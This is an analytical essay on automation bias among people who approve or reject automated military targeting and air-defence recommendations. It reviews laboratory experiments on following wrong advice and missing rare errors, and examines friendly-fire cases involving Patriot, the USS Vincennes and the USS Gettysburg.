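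In a third experiment, with 60 students, Manzey and colleagues raised the time per check to about 14 seconds. The longer checks did little to discourage students from checking, but adding another simultaneous task did affect their pattern of checking.

A flood could raise c much further, because every minute spent on one recommendation delays the rest. If six others are waiting, a ten-minute check adds an hour of combined delay. An approver who counts that whole hour as c, with L still at 100, would check only recommendations that are more than 60 per cent likely to be wrong. Checks can also catch fewer errors. If a check finds only half of them, the left side of the rule halves, and an approver who can consult only the yellow box has almost no reason to check.

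### Errors that reviewers miss while looking

Under the checking rule, inattention is a choice, but reviewers can also miss errors they are trying to find. Reviewers who must decide on every recommendation are looking for the mistaken ones, so they approve any they miss.

Good software makes wrong recommendations rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Nature* in 2005 with a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were hasty key presses, since the effect largely disappeared in their version of the task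 when people could correct their last answer. If that explanation holds for strike approvals, a short pause with a chance to reverse the decision would catch some errors, but it would do little for a reviewer who never noticed anything wrong.

People monitor automation less well when they have other tasks. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. The volunteers also had to notice when the system failed to correct a fault. They caught roughly a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when it varied. People who only monitored the engines caught nearly all of them, even with constant reliability. Researchers call this lapse complacency, but the volunteers had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need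 it. An officer who approves targets while answering a radio and tracking friendly units might do the same.

Attention also declines over a watch. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist studying why wartime radar operators missed submarines, had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. He reported in 1948 that they missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each later half-hour. A tired observer may also become less willing to report anything. In *Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks*, false reports fell from 15 per cent in the first period of a watch to 7.6 per cent in the fourth. With this kind of reluctance, a reviewer whose job is to report errors would raise fewer objections as the shift went on.

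The decline within a shift does not have to continue from week to week. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady fall in acceptance after launch. But they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

### Quotas, tempo and blame

An approver's superior can change the consequences of every choice the approver makes. Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, writes in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) that under time pressure military personnel "typically privilege action over non-action". The paper presents this as a general observation and reports no experiment to support it.

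Orders could still produce that preference. Suppose software is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and a check is worth 20 minutes of the approver's time but takes only ten. If a superior complains about every target that takes longer than five minutes, and the approver would do 15 minutes of extra work to avoid the complaint, checking becomes equivalent to 25 minutes of work. That is more than the check is worth, so the approver skips it, even though neither the software nor the approver's attention has changed.

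Whether pressure favours approval depends on which decisions it rewards or punishes. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour in the Scarlet Dragon exercises counted dismissals as well as selections, so it rewarded speed without favouring approval. Under a quota for strikes or approved targets, each rejection would take time without counting towards the total. Blame can also favour approval. If an inquiry follows every missed launcher but few wrong strikes, approving is safer for the approver's career.

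This part of the argument is the least tested. None of these experiments asked anyone to approve a strike. The closest in setting is *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), in which participants flew simulated drones and watched the ground while an unreliable aid monitored the aircraft's systems. The alarm experiments support the claims that people follow accurate alerts without checking and check less as accuracy rises. The attention experiments support the claim that people miss rare errors, particularly when busy. Applying these findings to officers deciding whether to kill someone is an inference. An officer may take that decision far more seriously than a student takes one about a container of chemicals, or may have made it so often that it has become routine. Experiments on wrong advice about targets are closer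 to the real decision, though following bad advice is only one step in the process.

### When a flood would lead to refusal

The same reasoning predicts mass dismissal under other conditions. Someone who has no time to check must weigh the loss from a wrong strike against G, the loss they expect from leaving a real target alone. Approving unchecked makes sense when (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L. If the two losses are equal, the approver should accept recommendations that are more likely right than wrong. If a wrong strike is four times as bad for the approver as a missed target, recommendations must be right more than 80 per cent of the time. That threshold falls to 20 per cent if missing the target is four times as bad. Air-defence crews are close to this last case because they may die if they ignore a real missile.

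Blanket refusal is therefore most likely when the software has a bad record and the force punishes wrong strikes more than missed ones. Both conditions could change quickly. Analysts who used Maven in Somalia, where by Kraus's account most early detections were wrong, would have had good reason to distrust the next one. An inquiry into a strike on civilians could suddenly raise L.

Staff may also turn the alerts off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitors, describes nurses ignoring alarms, and in some cases deliberately disabling them, after floods of false ones. This is dangerous because an occasional alarm is real. Experts who examined 315 conflict alerts from an air traffic system in West Africa judged 313 false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). A controller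 who ignored all 315 would have been right about more than 99 per cent of them but would have missed two real warnings.

A flood of alerts can hide real threats even when the software is accurate. If 400 recommendations expire before anyone examines them and 5 per cent are wrong, the other 380 are valid targets, some of which may be about to fire. Staff who spend the shift clearing alerts also have less time to search areas the software hasn't flagged.

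Whether they look there may depend on whether they know what the software misses. Dixon and colleagues gave some of their students an aid that stayed silent during 32 of 40 system failures, and the students still caught about 95 per cent of the failures it missed. They knew from the start that the aid would miss some, and after every trial the screen showed whether their answer was right. A headquarters, by contrast, may never learn about a launcher that both its staff and the software missed.

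## How often do people follow wrong advice about a target?

In experiments, the rate ranges from under 4 per cent to more than 60 per cent. It varies partly because only some tasks let people see that the advice is wrong, and partly because researchers calculate it differently. Some divide the errors by all the recommendations people received, and others by only the wrong ones. Many also don't compare the result with how often people err without advice, and that comparison can make the effect much smaller. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt pooled medical studies in 2012 and found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. For example, a doctor who errs in 20 per cent of cases without advice would err in about 25 per cent with wrong advice.

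Real accidents can't show how often people follow wrong advice rather than catch the error, because researchers pick these cases for having gone wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown's CSET, describes such cases, with harm ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

### Students who followed the aid against the gauges

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment that measured both omission and commission errors. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over about 67 minutes they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and showed which button to press.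 It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 41 per cent of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the six wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted each one was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them.

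On average, the students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Since they underestimated its accuracy, blind faith doesn't explain why they followed it. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) suggested that the gap should cause alarm about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. That trade is worthwhile if all errors are equally serious. It may not be in targeting, where an aid could increase both the number of correct decisions and the number of strikes on the wrong people.

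In a follow-up experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring while also doing multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. Adding a second reviewer may help little if both reviewers look at the same screen while busy with other work.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in airline-style cockpits and tried to make some of them feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had never appeared. A reviewer could therefore give a sincere but wrong answer when an investigator asks whether anything confirmed the target.

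### The first targeting tasks

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied this research to time-critical decision support systems in 2004. She argued that people given a computer's solution tend not to look for evidence against it, especially under time pressure. Her paper drew largely on aviation, so it gave a reason to test military tasks but did not establish how often people follow wrong advice in them.

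Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman ran such a test in 2007. Their 18 participants matched enemy units with friendly artillery in a simulated "sensor-to-shooter" task. One version of the software displayed the relevant data, while others recommended a choice. The software was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. When the more reliable software made a mistake, people's accuracy fell further if it had recommended a choice than if it had only displayed data. With the less reliable software, both kinds of help led people to make errors. The sample was tiny, but the difference matters for a system like Maven, which can both display data and recommend choices.

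*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) used the same task with 100 adults. A map showed three enemy units, six artillery units and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to choose the most dangerous enemy and the right artillery unit to attack it. The software recommended a pair, and participants could press a button to see the distances it was based on. Each person made 200 of these decisions, and the advice was wrong in 40 of them.

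Parasuraman and colleagues selected 50 people with each of two variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. When the advice was wrong, one group still chose correctly 86.5 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent. They say the genetic result needs replication. For targeting, the more useful finding is that both groups chose correctly more than three-quarters of the time despite wrong advice, in ten seconds or less.

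Obeying the software explains only some of the remaining errors. The weaker group had chosen wrongly 17.5 per cent of the time without any aid, so wrong advice added about seven percentage points to its error rate. The stronger group did slightly better against wrong advice than it had done alone, perhaps because the unaided round came first and people improved with practice. But in a block of 50 decisions where the advice was always right, almost nobody pressed the button to check it.

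### A robot that was guessing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest rates of people following wrong advice when deciding whether to kill. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could mean killing children.

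In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent. Both figures include cases where the robot happened to be right, and participants were somewhat less likely to change a correct first answer. Even so, the advice in the first experiment reduced accuracy from 72 per cent before participants heard from the robot to 54 per cent after it disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

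Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust AI, and by the usual definition it is, because random advice deserves no trust. That does not necessarily mean the participants were careless. They could not look at the symbol again, they never learned which answers had been right, and they were unsure of their own memory. Those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept them. People in the second experiment also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and deferring would have been sensible if that had been true.

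It would have been hard for people to notice something wrong with an adviser that disagreed half the time, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time should expect an independent adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time to disagree in 41 per cent of cases (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8). Over the experiment's 12 rounds, that is about five disagreements instead of six.

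The experiment therefore resembles the position of an analyst who has only the yellow box and a fading memory of the video, and it is weak evidence about an analyst who can open older photographs. The participants leaned towards restraint, as they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was not a model of how armed forces identify targets.

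### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest experiment, which involved a simpler judgement and about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with ten seconds for each of the first five and seven for each of the rest. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

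People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. On their account, people distrust AI when they know nothing about it, trust it too much when they know a little, and are more careful when they know a lot.

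The curve is suggestive, but it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A rate of 25 per cent means people relied on the advice more, but not necessarily too much. The far end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9, and only 25 people in the whole study answered both knowledge questions correctly.

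Most participants were also bad at telling the aircraft apart, so they had good reason to listen to a second opinion. With no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

The source of the advice mattered less than one might expect, and people showed no general trust or distrust of machines. When the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training", people changed their answer most often for a human analyst. When testing was still under way, they changed it more often for the algorithm.

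### The West Point cadets

The best evidence since Horowitz and Kahn's study suggests that the general public is not a fair stand-in for military personnel. They had argued that it was, because identifying an aircraft from a few features is not a task for senior experts. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

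Each round began with an image of an aircraft and a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of their tips and the shape of the tail. The participant answered, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. In the five easier rounds, all three features were at least partly visible, so a careful person could work out the answer. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where people could have seen that the advice was wrong.

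The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians. The study contains two sets of percentages for this, which are easy to confuse:

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to match wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice (about half of the total) | about 258 | about 796 |
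| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | about 7.8% | about 18.0% |
| Rate predicted by the study's statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 per cent includes rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice, so it would change with the software's accuracy even if the cadets behaved the same way. The 8.3 per cent is the better estimate of how often a cadet gives way when the AI is wrong, and it adjusts for differences between the two groups such as age, sex and practice scores. It is still a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

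Even that figure may be too low for some purposes, because a cadet who had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy had no correct answer to abandon when the AI wrongly agreed. The study does not count such cases as automation bias, but in a headquarters they would be wrong approvals. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were in practice, wrong advice contradicted a correct answer about 199 times. The cadets switched to the wrong answer in 20 of those cases, or about 10 per cent.

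### Did people reject good advice 45 per cent of the time?

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds, and the civilians did so in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Taken at face value, this would mean critics of AI targeting are worried about the wrong error.

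The figure is hard to interpret because the study counts a rejection whenever the advice was correct and the person did not change their answer. That seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer after the AI agreed. The AI gave the cadets correct advice in about 258 rounds, and the study counts 229 of those (89 per cent) as rejections. This high rate supports that reading, because cadets who got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right cannot have needed correcting that often.

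People can reject correct advice in the ordinary sense only if their first answer was wrong. Using the practice scores again, the cadets would have had about 59 chances to correct a mistake, and they took about 29 of them. On this rough estimate, they rejected good advice half the time and accepted bad advice a tenth of the time. Aversion would still be the more common fault, though the cadets may simply have been confident in their first answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate confidence from distrust of the AI.

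The civilians did worse. Following the AI's advice, they changed 143 right answers to wrong ones and only about 78 wrong answers to right ones. The advice in this experiment was no more accurate than chance, and such a result would be very unlikely with software that is right 95 per cent of the time.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and these cadets had more background in AI than the civilians. More of the cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas more of the civilians agreed than disagreed.

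But the statistical model gives this explanation little direct support. Belonging to the West Point group predicted who would follow wrong advice, but background in AI and attitudes towards it did not. The difference between the groups could reflect almost anything that distinguishes cadets from other young people. The cadets may have taken the task more seriously, for instance. They were also better at it, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, though practice scores did not predict errors in the model either.

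Another weakness is that the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. By then, millions of people had seen chatbots confidently make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues doubt that this changed the average person much, and testing a new civilian group would show whether it did. The cadets were also volunteers. Of the 529 invited, fewer than half completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit.

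The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in ordinary life, but in this experiment those advisers were wrong just as often as the untested ones, so the result is evidence against the cadets being well calibrated. An officer who hears that a system has passed its tests may likewise check its advice less carefully, even if the tests took place in different weather or against different targets.

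The adviser gave the cadets a one-word identification and a sentence about its testing, with no conversation and no reasons. It was much simpler than a chatbot, although Defense One described the cadets as less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot". A modern system that can argue fluently for its recommendation might persuade more cadets, or it might give them more to find fault with.

### Approving strikes and weighing lives

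A research article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment on approving strikes, a decision that involves more than identifying an aircraft. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but they caution that this is one study with clear limits.

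The experiment appears to be the one in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a journal article whose authors built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes an abstract that also seems to describe the experiment. According to that abstract, trust in the AI varied with the person, the perceived stakes and the information on the screen.

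This is good evidence against the idea that people approve whatever a computer suggests, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. Someone may approve fewer AI-recommended strikes than human-recommended ones and still fail to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Extra detail could help a reviewer judge the target, or it could simply make the recommendation look more thorough.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on a question with no correct answer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises, 41 with a humanoid robot as their adviser and 21 with a person. They then faced an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians, and chose among five options. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians. Almost half the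 cadets changed their choice (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person).

The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians at the cost of more soldiers. Of the 30 cadets who had already changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 ended up back at their original answers. Every cadet received advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked the same question three times. The robot had no more influence than the human. If a commander defers too easily to advice about acceptable civilian deaths, replacing the software with a staff officer may not help.

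There is even less evidence from serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys and experiments by Paul Lushenko, including one with members of the US military, which found that some military groups trust AI in principle but hold conservative views about how to use and oversee it. Unlike the aircraft task, which recorded what people did when AI was wrong, these findings cover only opinions about AI. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, and call for tests on sergeants and on officers in mid-career or later.

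### What raises and lowers the rate

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Could people check it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students | 6% | Yes, on the gauges and map | Followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, adults | 20% | Yes, on the map | Chose wrongly after 14% or 25% of wrong advice, depending on the group |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 50% | Yes, from the image | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
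| Kahn and colleagues, civilians | 50% | Yes, from the image | Followed about 18% of wrong advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues, students and online participants | 50% | No | Changed their answer in 58% or 67% of all disagreements |

In the experiments where people could check the advice, they resisted wrong advice better when there was more of it. The tasks differ too much for the table to prove a connection, but other research supports one. Kahn and colleagues report that a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People who never see an aid fail stop looking for failures, like the participants who ignored the button in the 50 error-free rounds.

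Judging before seeing the advice probably helps, since it gives people an answer of their own to defend, but it is clearly not enough. The West Point cadets and the people who worked with the guessing robot all judged first. The cadets, who could find the answer in the picture, mostly kept their answers, while the robot's partners, who had only a memory to go on, mostly changed theirs. In Skitka's simulator, by contrast, the instruction came first, and the student had to look for a reason to disobey it.

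The effect of time pressure, the factor that matters most for alert flooding, is less clear. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had a shorter time limit and also hid more of the aircraft, so either could be the cause. The speed of a task also doesn't predict its error rate across the experiments. People with ten seconds per decision resisted most of the wrong advice on the artillery map, while Skitka's students had an event to handle every 40 seconds on average and did much worse. The students were also steering throughout, so divided attention may matter more than time pressure.

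Training can lower the rate, depending on what it teaches. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, students who learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Learning about the errors did not reduce omission errors, however. Neither ordering students to check every instruction nor adding the word "verify" to the screen produced a significant improvement.

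### How close do these tasks come to a flood?

With a 5 per cent error rate, 30 of the invented headquarters' 600 daily recommendations are wrong. Its reviewers would approve two or three of these if they performed like the West Point cadets, and about 20 if they performed like Skitka's students. The experiments don't show which figure is more realistic, because none of them was designed to reproduce alert flooding.

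The cadets' survey covered ten aircraft and took a median of 12 minutes, including the questions about AI. They had no backlog and nobody waiting for an answer. Half the advice was wrong, which should have kept them alert. In a headquarters with accurate software, errors would be rarer, and people miss rare errors more often. For both reasons, 8 per cent is probably too low for an overloaded reviewer with the same evidence on the screen.

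Other differences could make real reviewers more careful. The students' mistakes killed no one, and the Carnegie experiment suggests that people become warier of AI advice when many civilians are at risk. Real reviewers may know the area and have colleagues to ask. An officer who expects an inquiry has more to lose than a cadet earning course credit. On the other hand, the cadets had no superior who wanted more targets, and they made their decisions while rested and safe.

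The largest gap in the evidence is what people do with recommendations they have no time to check. In the aircraft task, people had to answer "friendly" or "enemy" in every round, whereas a reviewer whose approval is required can also let a recommendation lapse. A direct test would keep the software and the targets the same, vary only how fast the recommendations arrive, let people leave some unanswered, and count how many they approved unchecked. Nobody appears to have published such a test with serving officers.

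## What happened in air defence, where operators had seconds?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the Patriot air-defence system fired at 11 targets they took to be enemy missiles. Nine were missiles, but the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. The Patriot crews were trained and fighting a real war, unlike the students and cadets in the experiments on wrong advice. Official investigators later reconstructed much of what the crews saw and did.

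Patriot combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers on the ground. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, because a ballistic missile leaves people too little time to handle each step themselves. Hawley argues that the army came out of the war with too much faith in the system, then cut its crews' training and let their level of experience fall.

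### A Tornado with a silent transponder

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the RAF Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. Their equipment sent the object an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code, but received no reply. The track now met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

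The software had classified the aircraft by its flight path and other features, including the missing reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. RAF investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The aircraft could also have identified itself with the simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through another battery's radio. Its crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly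 jet on its way home.

The army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The crews had practised recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its path was changing and the software would have reclassified it.

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that writers often cite the case as an example of automation bias. The operators could have overridden the classification but had almost no basis for doing so, because their one separate check, the IFF signal, appeared to confirm the software's mistake. They were therefore closer to the people who took advice from a guessing robot than to Skitka's students, who had correct gauges. The doctrine, more than the operators, placed too much trust in the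 system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. As a makeshift way to put a human back in the loop, batteries kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

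On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot in the rush. The interceptor, which carries its own seeker, searched for a missile, found none and hit a nearby F/A-18. UPI (2003) reported that its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named Patriot missiles among his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

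The official account differs slightly from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the command's published summary did not explain why. If Hawley is right, nobody was looking at the jet, so it was not misidentified. Either way, the agreement of two batteries must have seemed like strong confirmation, but it would have been weak evidence if the same interference affected both radars.

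An army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who it believed had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls that judgement hindsight bias. The case is a warning about approval procedures in general, because the person with the final say over the launch gave the decisive order without realising it was decisive.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, compared with 19 other vehicles for every launcher in the imaginary town.

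Suppose the software detects all nine missiles and also mistakes a small share of the friendly flights for missiles. The share of alerts that are right is then:

Share right = real missiles ÷ (real missiles + friendly flights × false-alarm rate)

| False alarms per friendly flight | False alerts | Real missiles | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
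| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |

Even if the software misclassifies only one friendly flight in 1,000, most of its alerts are false. The first row also shows why a silent transponder is weak evidence of a missile. If transponders failed on one friendly flight in 100, there would be 410 silent friendly aircraft and nine missiles. The one-in-100 rate is invented, but the Board found that the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises.

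Two of the 11 engagements (18 per cent) were wrong, or about one wrong firing for every 20,500 friendly flights. This is not the software's false-alarm rate, because crews may have dismissed other false alerts and, on Hawley's account, the second error did not begin with an aircraft. The Board adds that about 60 batteries were watching the same sky, so they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every battery had observed every flight once, a false-alarm rate of one in a million observations would have produced two or three false alerts.

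Even so, a crew may have good reason to fire. If they think letting a missile through is five times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, then under the rule for approving unchecked recommendations they should fire whenever the chance of a real missile is above one in six, or about 17 per cent. In the table's middle row the chance is 18 per cent, so they should fire at every alert, and about four in five of their shots would be at friendly aircraft. The remedy is better identification or a few more seconds, since telling the crew to be more careful gives them neither the information nor the time to tell a missile from a friendly aircraft.

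### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

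The Vincennes carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and directs the ship's weapons. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the navy's inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported. They believed that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, when it was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. Kahn and colleagues go further than these findings when they use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

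Aegis had the right measurements but did not label the track an airliner, because identifying the aircraft was the crew's job. The ship picked up the airliner's civilian transponder code, but an operator also reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, citing leaked findings, reported that the crew misread the data under stress and passed the errors on to the captain. Nobody seems to have rejected a correct recommendation.

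The equipment may have contributed to the mistake. Frank Carlucci, then defence secretary, announced changes to the devices that display information on approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both this disaster and the Patriot losses partly to flaws in how the military acquires and develops software.

The Vincennes case is therefore weaker evidence of misplaced distrust than its reputation suggests. It is good evidence that people can kill by mistake when the automated data are right, and that having a human decide does not guarantee a better decision. Distrust can also be correct. Coco recounts that in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly disbelieved a computer warning of incoming American missiles.

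The first official account of the Vincennes shoot-down was also badly wrong. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's later findings contradicted all three points. This is a reason for caution about accounts of more recent shoot-downs that investigators have yet to explain.

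### The Red Sea and the Gulf since 2024

The fullest recent inquiry concerns the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the ship fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking the ships that night.

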